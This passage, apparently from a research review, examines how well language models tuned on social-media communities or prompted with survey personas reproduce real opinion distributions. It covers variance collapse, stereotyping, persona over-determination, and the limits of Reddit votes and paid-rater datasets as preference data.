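Chu and colleagues also gave their tuned models a screening test for eating disorders. The test was designed for individuals and includes questions about eating behavior and concerns about weight and shape. Each model answered each question 50 times, and the researchers kept the most common answer. The model of the community that promotes eating disorders scored 45.0 for body-image concerns, compared with 13.3 for the model of the community that opposes them. The model tuned on tweets about keto and other diets scored 33.3 and also met the test's three other criteria for high risk. Chu and colleagues call this a concerning sign that the keto community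 may lead people towards eating disorders.

The order of the communities is plausible, but the scores do not measure how many members are at risk, because 50 answers from one model are not a survey of 50 members. Asking the model 5,000 times would measure its tendencies more precisely but add no information about people.

Taking the majority also hides how common an answer is, even among the model's own answers. If the model gives a worrying answer to a question 30% of the time, the majority of 50 answers will almost always be reassuring. If it gives the worrying answer 60% of the time, the majority will be worrying in about nine runs out of ten. A community where three in ten members have a serious problem could look healthy, and one where six in ten have it could look as if everyone does. The combined answers may also fit no actual person, like the three judges' majority verdicts.

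*Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) distinguishes two ways of using a model to study opinion. In emulation, the model answers as one participant at a time, and the researcher adds up many answers to see how opinion divides. In estimation, the researcher asks the model directly what share of the group would choose each option. Chu and colleagues begin with emulation, but their majority vote discards the distribution of answers that emulation is meant to provide.

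Keeping all 50 answers would be an improvement, but the percentages would still depend on the tweets. People who are struggling with food probably tweet about it more than people who aren't. Few tweets directly answer a clinical questionnaire, so the model has to generalise from how people write about food to what they would tick on a form. Someone who jokes about starving before a holiday, for example, might tick nothing worrying.

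### The missing survey of members

No published study appears to have compared a community-tuned model with a survey of that community's members, whether or not the survey included lurkers. Nearly all the tests measure how faithfully a model reproduces the community's text, and the surveys researchers have used were of other people. Goyal and colleagues tuned and tested models on subreddit votes, which record what readers reward rather than what members believe.

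He and colleagues tried to survey members by posting questions on the subreddits, but moderators removed the posts immediately and some subreddits banned the researchers' accounts. Even if the posts had stayed up, the answers would have come only from people willing to reply in public. Chu and colleagues thought that screening members of eating-disorder communities would be impractical and potentially unethical. These obstacles are part of the reason researchers build community-tuned models, but they also make it hard to check whether the models are right.

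Tuning on social media can bring models closer to human opinion in general. In *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026), tuning raised most models' scores on SimBench, a benchmark of how well models simulate people's answers, but the scores of a model that was already strong changed little or fell slightly. The researchers grouped users by several kinds of behavior, so they could include people who interacted with posts but wrote none. They warn that the benchmark is only a proxy, and models with higher scores did not write more like people. A higher score also doesn't show that a model has become more like the users whose activity it was trained on.

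Ahnert, Pellert and colleagues (2024) come closest to the missing comparison in *Extracting Affect Aggregates from Longitudinal Social Media Data with Temporal Adapters*. They collected 13.6 million tweets by 21,576 British Twitter users from November 2019 to June 2020, including the first Covid lockdown. They kept retweets and replies, removed organisations and accounts with very low or very high activity, and chose equal numbers of men and women. Excluding accounts by activity limits the influence of the heaviest posters, but it also leaves out people who hardly ever post.

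The researchers tuned Llama 3 8B separately on each week's tweets. They then asked each week's model questions from the polling company YouGov, such as how people had felt in the past week, and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. YouGov had put the same mood question to about 2,000 British adults every week. For several emotions, the models' weekly figures closely tracked the survey's.

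A match with YouGov's survey is better evidence than a match with the posts, because the survey records people's answers to a questionnaire. It is also a harder test than asking which party is warmer, since the model has to track changes over 35 weeks. But a correlation over time doesn't show whether the model gets the level right. If fear rose from 10% to 30% in the survey and from 40% to 80% in the model, the two could be perfectly correlated even though the model was always far too high. Mood during a pandemic may also be an easy case, because a lockdown frightens people who tweet and people who don't at the same time. Opinions on taxes or abortion have no such common cause. YouGov's respondents also represented British adults rather than the Twitter panel, so a difference between the model and the survey could come from what people chose to tweet, an error in the tuning, or a real difference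 between the panel and the country.

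## What silicon sampling shows about distortions the model adds

A community-tuned model could misrepresent a forum even if every member had posted equally often. If researchers collected one honest post about the marijuana tax from each of the invented forum's 1,000 members, lurkers included, a model that always gave the more common answer would still never express the view of the 413 members who want a high tax. Better data would not fix this, because the error comes from the model.

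Silicon sampling offers the best evidence about distortions the model adds. Researchers usually give a general model a description of a real survey respondent, called a persona, and ask it to answer the survey as that person. Because the personas come from a survey, nobody gets extra weight for posting a lot. Errors in the answers therefore come mostly from the model or from the lack of detail in the personas. But these studies do not completely remove the effects of unequal posting, because some people wrote far more of the model's pretraining text than others.

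### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

Argyle and colleagues introduced silicon sampling in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They argued that a language model contains many biases rather than one, and that a suitable persona can bring out the opinions typical of a particular group. They proposed four criteria for algorithmic fidelity:

- People cannot tell the model's answers from human ones.
- Readers can infer the persona from the answers.
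- The answers follow naturally from the persona in form, tone and content.
- Ideas, demographics and behavior are related to each other as they are in human data.

GPT-3 did well on these criteria. Argyle and colleagues had it play real survey respondents and list words describing Democrats and Republicans. Judges thought people had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Tastes without distinction* that GPT-3's silicon respondents had a 0.391 probability of voting for Mitt Romney in the 2012 presidential election, compared with 0.404 for the people in the survey. But *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this work compared patterns across the whole sample and did not check whether GPT-3 got each person's answer right.

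In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar and colleagues compared the spread of models' answers with the spread of human answers on 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. According to Ku and colleagues' summary of the result, models' opinions tend to cluster around those of younger, liberal people in rich Western democracies.

Bisbee and colleagues were more critical of the whole method in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024). They gave ChatGPT the personas of 7,530 respondents to the American National Election Studies and had it rate social and political groups from 0 to 100. Its average ratings were all within one standard deviation of the human averages, but its ratings varied less than the human ones, and the personas were more hostile to the other side than real partisans were. The researchers also estimated how characteristics such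 as age and education were related to the ratings. Of these estimates, 48% differed significantly from those based on human answers, and about a third of that 48% had the opposite sign.

Because ChatGPT's answers vary too little, someone who used them to plan a study of growing hostility between the parties would conclude that 33 participants were enough, while the human data imply that the study needs nearly ten times as many.

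### GPT-5.4 in Singapore

ChatGPT has improved a great deal since then, so Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) repeated this kind of test with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*. They described 2,012 Singaporean respondents to the World Values Survey using 14 characteristics, such as age, religion and occupation, and generated 30 silicon versions of each person. The questions covered eight possible effects of immigration and whether 19 acts, from divorce to terrorism, could ever be justified.

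In the usual, slow method, the model answers a few questions at a time and starts afresh before the next few. In the fast method, it answers the whole questionnaire at once.

| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the mean, in human standard deviations | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Standard deviation of answers, as a share of the human one | 24% | 23% |
| Correlation with human links between immigration attitudes | 0.28 | 0.42 |
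| Correlation with human links between moral attitudes | 0.57 | 0.69 |

The last two rows compare how strongly each pair of attitudes goes together in the silicon and human samples. When Lam and colleagues redrew a sample from the human respondents, the correlation was at least 0.998. The fast method did slightly better on most measures and took about 50 hours instead of 335. It may preserve the links between attitudes better because the model's earlier answers can influence its later ones, although Lam and colleagues did not test this.

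On eight of the 27 questions, every silicon respondent gave the same answer with both methods. For example, all of them said that benefit fraud is never justifiable, which is 1 on a scale from 1 to 10, while the human average was 2.51. "Never" was probably the most common human answer too, so the model may well have been right about the typical Singaporean, but it left out everyone who disagreed.

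### Why the same answer keeps coming back

This narrowing is called variance collapse. Suppose that 70% of the people who fit a persona would answer yes to a question. In a good silicon sample, the model would answer yes in about 70 of 100 separate attempts. Jang and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could match percentages stated in the prompt. When they asked it to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it chose A in all 200 attempts. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of attempts. But when they asked it to describe the 70/30 split in a single answer, it gave the right percentages. A lack of information about some social group cannot explain these failures, since the prompts contained everything the model needed.

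The same thing happened with real opinions. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer Pew questions in the role of different personas, and repeated some of the combinations of persona and question 50 times. In 57% of these combinations, the answer was the same every time. They measured the error in the overall results by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change to match the human percentages:

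total variation distance = ½ × sum over options of |model's share − human share|

The distance was 0.46 when they added up the personas' answers and 0.22 when they asked the model directly what percentage of people would choose each option. Drawing each question's personas from the people who had answered it made no significant difference, so a poor choice of personas did not cause the larger distance.

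Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to respond to requests, seems to make the problem much worse. After pretraining, a model gives some probability to each of several plausible answers. Instruction tuning then trains the model on one good response to a request, or rewards it for producing one, which makes the best response more likely and the others less likely. Jang and colleagues tested three models on artificial targets, such as the 70/30 split, before and after instruction tuning.

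| Model | Average error before | Average error after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

In OLMo-2, a model whose developers released every stage of its training, the error rose at each stage after pretraining, from 0.24 to 0.44 in total. All three models were also unreliable before instruction tuning, failing on both of the harder targets with five options.

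Raising the temperature makes less likely answers more common, but not by enough. For some targets, GPT-4o's most likely answer was more than a million times as probable as the second most likely. Restoring a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI allows at most 2. Jang and colleagues had more success by varying the wording of the question and the order of the options from one persona to the next, which reduced the error on the Pew questions from 0.46 to 0.36.

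### Do ordinary statistical models have the same problem?

Ku and colleagues argue that variance collapse comes partly from prediction itself. Using a 2024 survey of 1,206 people in Taiwan, they gave three language models five demographic facts about each person, the person's answers to 28 questions, and the percentage of the public that chose each option. The models then predicted that person's answers to 14 other questions. The researchers compared these predictions with those of conventional statistical methods trained on other respondents' answers.

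| Method | Exactly right | Spread of predictions, as a share of the true spread |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, demographics only | 47.0% | 38% |
| Random forest, demographics and 28 answers | 58.3% | 72% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% | 84% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% | 85% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.6% | 67% |

The random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, was the most accurate method but lost more of the spread than two of the language models. There is a good mathematical reason for this. People's answers vary partly because of things the researcher knows about them and partly because of everything else:

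variance of answers = variance of the predictable part + variance of the rest

The best possible guesses about individual people reproduce only the predictable part of the variation between them. If the known facts explain a share R² of the variance, the standard deviation of the guesses is √R² times the human standard deviation. A realistic R² for a detailed persona is 19%, so even the best possible guesses would have only 44% of the human standard deviation.

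This is a fair reply to the claim that a narrow spread proves language models are unusually bad at prediction. It is a weaker defense of silicon samples, which are supposed to stand in for a sample of people rather than give a best guess for each person. A statistician can restore the missing spread in a random forest's predictions by drawing answers at random from the probabilities it estimates. That won't work with a language model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer.

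Ku and colleagues also told the models how the public's answers were divided, which may have helped keep their predictions spread out. GPT-5.4 wasn't given this information in Singapore, and its predictions kept even less of the spread than the logistic regression's did in Taiwan. The comparison is rough because the two surveys used different questions, but it suggests that a lack of information about each person doesn't fully explain the lost spread.

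A realistic spread of answers can also hide poor predictions. On a scale from independence for Taiwan to unification with China, the answers from Qwen3.5 and gpt-oss varied more than the real ones. The language models averaged 23% accuracy on this question, compared with 56% for the random forest.

### Matching answers but not people

A silicon sample may have the right percentages for every question but combine the answers in ways the community's members don't. Suppose half of a forum wants both a high marijuana tax and a ban on marijuana advertising, and the other half wants neither. A silicon sample in which half the respondents want only the tax and half want only the ban would match the percentages, but no respondent would hold the same pair of views as any member of the forum.

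Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, developed a measure that detects this. They treat each respondent's answers to 100 questions as a point, and find the distance from each human to the nearest generated respondent. They then divide by the distance between humans:

respondent coverage gap = (95th percentile of the distance from a human to the nearest generated respondent) ÷ (95th percentile of the distance from a human to the nearest other human)

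A value of 1 means the generated respondents cover the human ones as well as another human sample would. Higher values mean some human respondents have no one like them in the silicon sample. Kumagae and Kaneko tested six language models on American respondents to the World Values Survey and the 2024 American National Election Studies. The models answered one question at a time, with up to three of the same silicon respondent's earlier answers in the prompt.

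| Source of respondents | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Another human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical model that includes links between pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn separately from the human percentages | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| The same six, after correcting their percentages | 1.13 to 1.15 | 1.18 to 1.23 |

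All six models did worse than a program that ignores a respondent's other answers and picks each answer at random, in proportion to the percentage of people who gave it. The program had the advantage of using the survey results that the models were meant to reproduce. But correcting the models' percentages gave them the same information, and they still did much worse than another human sample.

Some models, including Llama-3.3-70B, produced respondents whose answers clustered around a few typical combinations. On the election survey, others produced combinations unlike those of any human respondent. Adding more silicon respondents helped only slowly. Three of the models still fell short with 10,000 silicon respondents for every 100 humans, and the trend suggested they would need more than half a million.

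Ma and colleagues found a similar problem with musical taste. They had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 answer as 9,249 Americans who had said which of 17 genres they liked. The average link between two genres was about as strong in the silicon samples (0.247) as among the humans (0.264), but the links were between the wrong genres, and the correlation between the silicon and human links was only 0.06. Among humans, for example, liking blues went with liking classic rock (0.40, against 0.04 in the silicon samples), and liking hip-hop had little to do with liking bluegrass (0.07, against 0.61).

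### Personas that explain too much

The attributes in a persona explain little of the variation in most people's opinions. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, tested this with data from 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey in 28 countries. Each persona had 31 attributes, including country, age, health and the person's answers to 21 questions about values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 other questions in the role of each persona. The 31 attributes explained 19% of the variance in the humans' answers, 70% in Gemini's and 73% in GPT-5-mini's. Suchecki and Florès call the models' stronger dependence on the persona over-determination.

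This seems to happen because the models rely on whichever attribute sounds most like the question. When GPT-5-mini answered whether the government should reduce income differences, how much the persona valued equal treatment accounted for 67% of the variation that the persona's attributes explained. Among the humans, that value accounted for 14%, and the person's country mattered more. Evidently, many Europeans care about equality but don't want the government to redistribute income, or the other way round. The models make people seem more consistent than they are. Human answers to the 15 questions varied in roughly ten independent ways, and the models' answers in about five.

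The answers therefore described the average person who fit a persona well, but the actual person behind it poorly. Gemini's answers had a correlation of 0.59 with the estimated average answer of people who fit the persona, higher than the 0.44 for real people's answers, but only 0.28 with the answers of the actual person. Asking GPT-5-mini the same question repeatedly added little, because its answers varied only 12% as much as humans' answers vary for reasons the persona doesn't explain.

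Over-determination can also make answers vary too much. When Suchecki and Florès asked whether children should learn obedience above all, differences between personas alone produced more variance in the models' answers than existed among all the human respondents. Answers become too similar within a persona and too different between personas. That would explain why Bisbee and colleagues found both too little variation and too much hostility between the parties. It may also explain why silicon Europeans varied much more than silicon Singaporeans, whose personas included nothing about their values.

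When the attribute is a social identity, the distortion produces a stereotype. Among the Americans in Ma and colleagues' study, women were about 11 percentage points more likely than otherwise similar men to like Broadway musicals, and in the silicon samples the gap was about 45 points larger. Women were also 5 points more likely to like country music, which doesn't fit the stereotype, and that difference nearly disappeared in the silicon samples.

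In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) compared four models with 3,200 participants from 16 demographic groups. They found that the models misportrayed groups, giving them views their members don't hold, and flattened them, making their members seem more alike than they are. They also warned that prompting a model with an identity can essentialize that identity, treating it as though it determined what a person thinks.

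A likely cause of misportrayal is that people rarely state their identity before giving an opinion. Much of the text that links an identity to an opinion is therefore commentary about the group, often by outsiders. A model that learns from this text will reproduce the group's reputation along with its members' views. More text about a group won't necessarily help. Ma and colleagues expected the models to do worst on people who are underrepresented in training data, but the models were slightly worse at matching the tastes of white, richer and more educated respondents.

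### Opinions that did not come from the persona

A persona leaves out most facts about a person, so the model fills the gaps with what it learned in earlier training. If it fills them the same way for everyone, the whole sample shifts in one direction, and adding more personas will not cancel the error. In Suchecki and Florès's study, the average answer was off by 0.44 human standard deviations for Gemini and 0.50 for GPT-5-mini. Both models portrayed people as more worried about climate change, more supportive of redistribution and less religious than they were.

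Interest in politics was the most extreme case. One in five humans said they were not at all interested, but the models gave that answer only one time in a thousand. GPT-5-mini answered "Quite interested" for 88.6% of its personas, compared with 33.2% of the humans.

These shifts could come from pretraining or later training, and the study cannot separate the two. People with no interest in politics presumably write little about it, so pretraining text may leave them out just as a forum's posts leave out lurkers. Later training could have a similar effect by rewarding answers that make the assistant seem thoughtful and well informed. Suchecki and Florès mention, as context rather than an explanation, that Santurkar and colleagues had reported left-leaning opinions in some models trained on human feedback.

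Ku and colleagues tested one possible cause by editing their three models to remove the tendency to refuse requests, which developers add for safety. The spread of gpt-oss's predictions rose from 85% to 90% of the true spread, while Gemma 3's fell from 67% to 45%. This kind of safety training therefore doesn't affect the spread of answers in the same way in every model. This doesn't conflict with Jang and colleagues' finding, since the edited models kept most of their instruction tuning.

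### Which distortions a community-tuned model should inherit

All of these studies prompted general models, and none tuned a model on a community's posts, so any conclusions from them about community-tuned models are inferences.

Whether variance collapse carries over probably depends on the starting model and the form of the training examples. Jang and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-Coder, which was further trained on trillions of tokens that were not instructions. Its average error was 0.17, close to its starting model's 0.20, while the instruction-tuned version's was 0.54. Raw posts aren't instructions either, so a model without instruction tuning, like the GPT-2 that Jiang and colleagues trained on partisan tweets, will probably keep much of the posts' variety. The digests from He and colleagues are more likely to cause collapse, because they give only one answer per forum to each question.

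The effect of tuning an instruction-tuned model on raw posts is harder to predict. Chu and colleagues' training data pairs the same instruction with many different tweets, which should teach a model to vary its tweets. But the model may still answer a questionnaire the same way every time, because the tweets don't train it to vary those answers.

Asking the model for percentages may also work less well for a forum than for a country, because pretraining text contains many reports of national polls, but hardly any forum has been polled. Jang and colleagues warn that such estimates may be less accurate for unfamiliar groups, and that nobody can check their accuracy without human data.

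Stereotyping should carry over most strongly when researchers put the forum's name in the prompt, since the name works like a persona with one attribute. A model answering as r/Conservative may give the standard conservative answer to every question, even though many members disagree with that answer on some issues. Tuning on members' own words should weaken the influence of what outsiders say about the forum. But if members exaggerate their views to fit in, the model will learn the exaggerated versions.

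The failure to reproduce whole people is likely to be at least as bad. Researchers usually train on posts one at a time, so the model never sees which opinions come from the same member. They also often ask each question in a separate session, which makes the answers independent. Even if the model matched every human percentage, its combinations of answers would be no more accurate than those produced by drawing each answer separately from the human percentages, which gave coverage gaps of 1.16 and 1.25 in Kumagae and Kaneko's tests. Keeping each member's posts together in training might help. Asking all the questions in one session might also help, since including all of a silicon respondent's earlier answers in the prompt reduced the gap for all six models on both surveys.

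Fine-tuning should reduce shifts in the average answer on subjects that members often post about. On other subjects, the tuned model may express the starting model's opinions in the forum's tone.

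## Votes and paid ratings as preference data

Lurkers write nothing for a model to learn from, but some of them vote. Votes are a form of preference data, meaning records of which of several texts people prefer, and developers train models on such records. Subramanyam, Chou and colleagues (2024) note in *Enabling Cross-Platform Comparison of Online Communities Using Content and Opinion Similarity* that a Reddit account gets only one vote on each post or comment. Someone who writes 200 comments therefore gets no more votes on any one of them than a lurker does.

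That limit could reverse the result on the invented forum. Suppose one comment argues for a high marijuana tax, another argues against it, and everyone who votes upvotes the comment they agree with. If only the 100 authors vote, the high tax wins by 53 to 47. If 30 of the 900 lurkers also vote, and they are typical of lurkers, the result is a tie. If 90 typical lurkers vote, the high tax loses by 101 to 89, even though 74.5% of the posts support it.

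### From upvotes to training pairs

In *COMPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) turned Reddit votes into 1.37 million training examples from 187 subreddits. Each example contains a question, a reply with more upvotes and a reply with fewer. Early replies have more time to collect votes, so the researchers paired two replies only if the later one had at least twice as many upvotes as the earlier one. They kept no more than five pairs from each thread.

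A common way to learn from such pairs is to train a reward model, which reads a text and returns a single number, its reward. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, converts two rewards into the probability that people will prefer one text to the other:

probability that A beats B = e^(reward of A) ÷ (e^(reward of A) + e^(reward of B))

If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%, and it rises as A's reward pulls ahead. Training a reward model uses the same logarithmic penalty as next-word training, so the best fit again matches the observed frequencies. If A wins a share s of its comparisons with B, the best-fitting rewards satisfy

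reward of A − reward of B = ln(s ÷ (1 − s))

Developers can then train a language model to write texts that earn high rewards, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Kumar and colleagues used a shortcut, direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. This method makes the winning reply more likely and the losing one less likely, compared with a frozen copy of the language model saved before this stage.

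Turning votes into pairs discards the margin of victory. If the comment against the tax won by 101 to 89 in every thread, every pair would record a win for that side. With s equal to 1, the formula gives an infinite gap, so training would keep pushing the two rewards apart for as long as it continued. If each voter's choice were a separate comparison, the gap would be only ln(101 ÷ 89), or 0.13. Kumar and colleagues' two-to-one rule would exclude a result this close, which avoids the exaggeration but leaves the model with no examples from the questions that divide the forum most evenly.

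### What a model gains from a subreddit's votes

Kumar and colleagues trained one model for each of five groups of subreddits and put the subreddit's name in front of every question. For comparison, they trained other models without the names. They then asked GPT-4 which of two generated replies would get more upvotes on the question's subreddit.

| Group of subreddits | Vote winners that a reward model identified without the name | With the name | Wins for the model trained with names over the one without | Wins for replies written for a random subreddit over replies for the right one |
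|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 65.7% | 66.0% | 56.7% | 47.8% |
| Science | 66.1% | 66.2% | 55.6% | 44.2% |
| History | 64.1% | 65.2% | 62.3% | 43.8% |
| Politics | 63.4% | 64.2% | 59.7% | 41.2% |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3% | 64.5% | 55.0% | 46.1% |

Votes are evidently hard to predict from text. The reward models identified about 65% of the winners, compared with 50% for guessing, even though every winner had at least twice as many votes as the loser. The name made little difference to the reward models, but it mattered more when the models wrote replies, particularly about history and politics.

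The losing replies were also useful. Models trained on both winning and losing replies beat models trained only on the winners in every group. Training only on the winners is close to ordinary fine-tuning on a forum's posts, and for those models, adding the subreddit's name hardly changed how often GPT-4 chose their output, except in the history group.

Human judges were less decisive than GPT-4. Across eight subreddits, they chose the model trained with names 46.5% of the time and the one trained without them 37.1% of the time, and called the rest ties. The gap was widest on r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%. But the researchers could not recruit enough members of each subreddit, so they looked for similar people. For r/AskWomen, for example, they looked for women who used Reddit. Only 58% of the judges were at least occasional users of the subreddit they judged, and the others spent five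 to ten minutes browsing it first. The judges also predicted what would be popular in the subreddit instead of giving their own opinion. The study therefore shows that votes can teach a model what is popular in a subreddit, but the researchers didn't ask members whether the replies represent them.

### Recognising what a community rewards

For VASTU, Goyal and colleagues gave models the simpler task of telling whether a community had liked a real comment. They took 75,000 comments posted in 15 subreddits in 2016 and early 2017. Half had scores (upvotes minus downvotes) in the top 5% for their subreddit, and the other half came from the bottom 70%.

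They measured success with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen high-scoring comment above a randomly chosen low-scoring one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Rating comments by how inoffensive they are | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o, given the comment only | 0.58 |
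| GPT-4o, also given the subreddit's description and the comment being answered | 0.62 |
| Gemma-3-4B after tuning, given the same information | 0.71 |
| ModernBERT, trained on all 15 subreddits together | 0.73 |
| ModernBERT, trained separately on each subreddit | 0.74 |

ModernBERT is an encoder, a model that converts text into numbers for tasks such as classification rather than generating text. Its lead over GPT-4o is partly an artefact of the scoring, because it gave each comment a graded probability while GPT-4o answered only yes or no. For yes-or-no answers, AUROC is the average of two success rates, so a model that spotted 20% of the popular comments and correctly rejected 96% of the others would score 0.58, even if it could have ranked the comments well. Gemma also answered with a label, so its nine-point lead over GPT-4o is a fairer measure of what training on votes adds. Newer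 general models might narrow that lead.

With simple prompts, the general models missed more than 80% of the comments that communities had upvoted. In the mistakes that Goyal and colleagues read, GPT-4o often rejected short jokes, swearing and references that only regulars would understand. Training a model to be a polite and thorough assistant may have this side effect. Communities also differed in what they upvoted. Supportive language was the best sign of a popular comment on the advice subreddits, but it counted slightly against comments about gaming, science and politics.

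Yet ModernBERT did almost as well when trained on all the subreddits together as when trained on each one separately, so much of what it learned was common to all of them. Goyal and colleagues' low-scoring group is also a poor sample of what communities dislike, because it probably contains many comments that hardly anyone voted on.

Subramanyam and colleagues separated dislike from indifference by comparing comments that scored −2 or lower with those that scored 25 or higher. They tuned Llama 2 on each of 30 subreddits to tell the two groups apart. Its F1 score, which measures both how many comments in a category a model finds and how many it labels correctly as belonging there, ranged from 0.65 on r/liberalgunowners to 0.90 on r/politics. Without tuning, the score was never above 0.48, even with five examples in the prompt. They also applied a model trained on one subreddit's votes to comments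 from another, reasoning that if it still predicted the votes well, the two communities shared opinions and not just subjects. This is a useful way to compare what voters on different forums reward, but it doesn't compare anything else about the forums.

### What a vote measures and who casts it

A high score means that many people saw a comment and enough of them approved of it. Luck in timing can be decisive. Olson (2015), in *Over half of all reddit posts go completely ignored*, recounts Eric Gilbert's finding that about 52% of the links that became popular on r/pics had attracted no attention the first time someone posted them. The link was the same each time, so its quality can't explain the difference. Reddit also shows high-scoring comments more prominently, so they can collect still more votes.

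Voters also follow one another. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, tested this by adding random votes to real posts and comments. An extra upvote raised a post's final score by 11.0% on average but had no such effect on comments. An extra downvote lowered a post's final score by 5.2% and a comment's by 37.4%. Allowing one vote per account therefore doesn't give voters equal influence, because early votes affect what later voters see and do. One early downvote from a hostile reader could be enough to leave a comment expressing a minority opinion with a low score.

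The best evidence on who votes comes from a log of 309 Reddit users' activity on the site over a year. According to *Consumers and Curators* (2017), voting made up less than 1% of the recorded actions for about half of them. *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018) reports that 16% of the users produced more than half of all interactions with content, and that in 73% of cases, users voted on a post after seeing only its title. Such a vote is weak evidence about the argument in a linked article, though someone who votes on a comment has presumably at least glanced at it. The sample is small and the log is old, but it suggests that participation is also very unequal among voters. A member who votes in every thread influences far more training pairs than one who votes twice a year.

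Votes may still come from a broader group than posts do. Women on Reddit seem to be less likely than men to post or comment but about as likely to vote, so a model trained on votes might represent them better. However, Zhao and colleagues found in their survey of political subreddits that people are also somewhat reluctant to upvote opinions they think are unpopular. And if self-silencing keeps an opinion out of a thread, nobody can upvote it.

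Researchers can't easily correct for any of this, because Reddit publishes total scores but not individual votes. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they had to assume everyone in a subreddit has the same preferences.

### Polls on social media

Polls avoid some of these problems, since a lurker can answer one without writing anything and the results include the losing options. For *MindVote*, Mao, Tao and Wang (2025) collected 1,959 polls from Reddit and the Chinese site Weibo, each with more than 100 votes, and translated every poll, bringing the total to 3,918. In one, 6,567 Reddit users said how threatened they felt by the prospect of AI replacing their job. The researchers gave 15 models notes on the site, the subject and recent events, and asked them to predict how the votes in each poll divided.

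They kept only polls whose options have a natural order, such as "not at all" to "very", and scored predictions by how far the predicted votes would have to move along that scale to match the real result. A perfect prediction scores 1. The best model, OpenAI's o3, averaged 0.892, compared with 0.701 for a guess that divided the votes equally and 0.972 for a fresh sample of the same voters. Removing the notes lowered the models' scores by about 6% on average, so part of their accuracy came from information about the voters in the prompt.

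Three models from *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, all tuned on survey results, did worse than general versions of the same models. The general version of Llama-3-70B, for example, scored 0.844, while the survey-tuned version scored 0.805. Mao and colleagues conclude that tuning on surveys prepares models poorly for the messier opinions on social media. But the survey-tuned models started from versions without instruction tuning, which could explain some of the gap, because the task required them to follow elaborate instructions.

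The polls' voters aren't a random sample either, since they are people who happened to see a poll and cared enough to click. Some of the polls come from r/poll, a general polling subreddit whose voters may share little beyond an interest in polls. Mao and colleagues also didn't tune any model on a forum's posts. A researcher who had done so could compare the model's answers with polls from the same forum, which would at least include lurkers who vote.

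### Raters whom researchers choose

Researchers who pay people to rate texts can decide whom to ask and how much each person contributes. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people through Prolific for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, including samples from the United States and Britain matched to the census by age, sex and ethnicity. They asked each person to hold six conversations with chatbots: two about anything, two about something the person valued and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

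*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces a larger dataset called Community Alignment. Its communities are the populations of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India), not online forums. Raters chose the best of four answers to set questions and to questions they wrote themselves. Zhang and colleagues compare both datasets with HH, an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged answers for helpfulness and harmlessness.

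| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Mean comparisons per rater | 1,473 | 18 | 65 |
| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Can users of the data tell raters apart? | No | Yes | Yes |

In PRISM and Community Alignment, the mean number of contributions per rater is close to the median, so a few people can't have supplied most of the ratings. On the invented forum, authors wrote a mean of 24.5 posts but a median of 5. Community Alignment's busiest rater still completed 249 conversations, compared with a median of 26.

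Paying raters didn't make them representative. In Community Alignment, men made up 69% of the Indian raters, and people over 55 had so much trouble with the software that many needed help by video call. Zhang and colleagues recruited again from groups they had missed, then selected 2,215 raters who roughly match their countries' populations by age, gender and ethnicity. All the raters needed some English, even those who rated answers in Hindi or Portuguese.

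The choice of raters affects which model wins. Kirk and colleagues found that Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among people from Africa than overall, and that Llama-7B ranked seven places lower among people from Asia. They also drew small groups of Americans at random, let each group pick its favourite model and measured how much other people liked the choice. When only men chose, the result tended to suit everyone else less well. When only white people chose, the average rating across the whole population rose slightly, but people who weren't white were worse off. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when it appeared alongside three others picked at random.

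Neither dataset can represent a particular forum, because the raters weren't recruited as members of one. But a researcher could apply the same method to a forum by paying a sample of its members, including lurkers, to each make the same number of comparisons between answers.

### A hundred raters and two answers

Equal numbers of comparisons per rater matter because the Bradley–Terry model counts comparisons, not people. Suppose 100 raters compare answer A with answer B, and each always picks the same answer. Sixty prefer A and make 2 comparisons each, while forty prefer B and make 10 each.

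| | Raters | Comparisons each | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer A | 60 | 2 | 120 |
| Prefer B | 40 | 10 | 400 |

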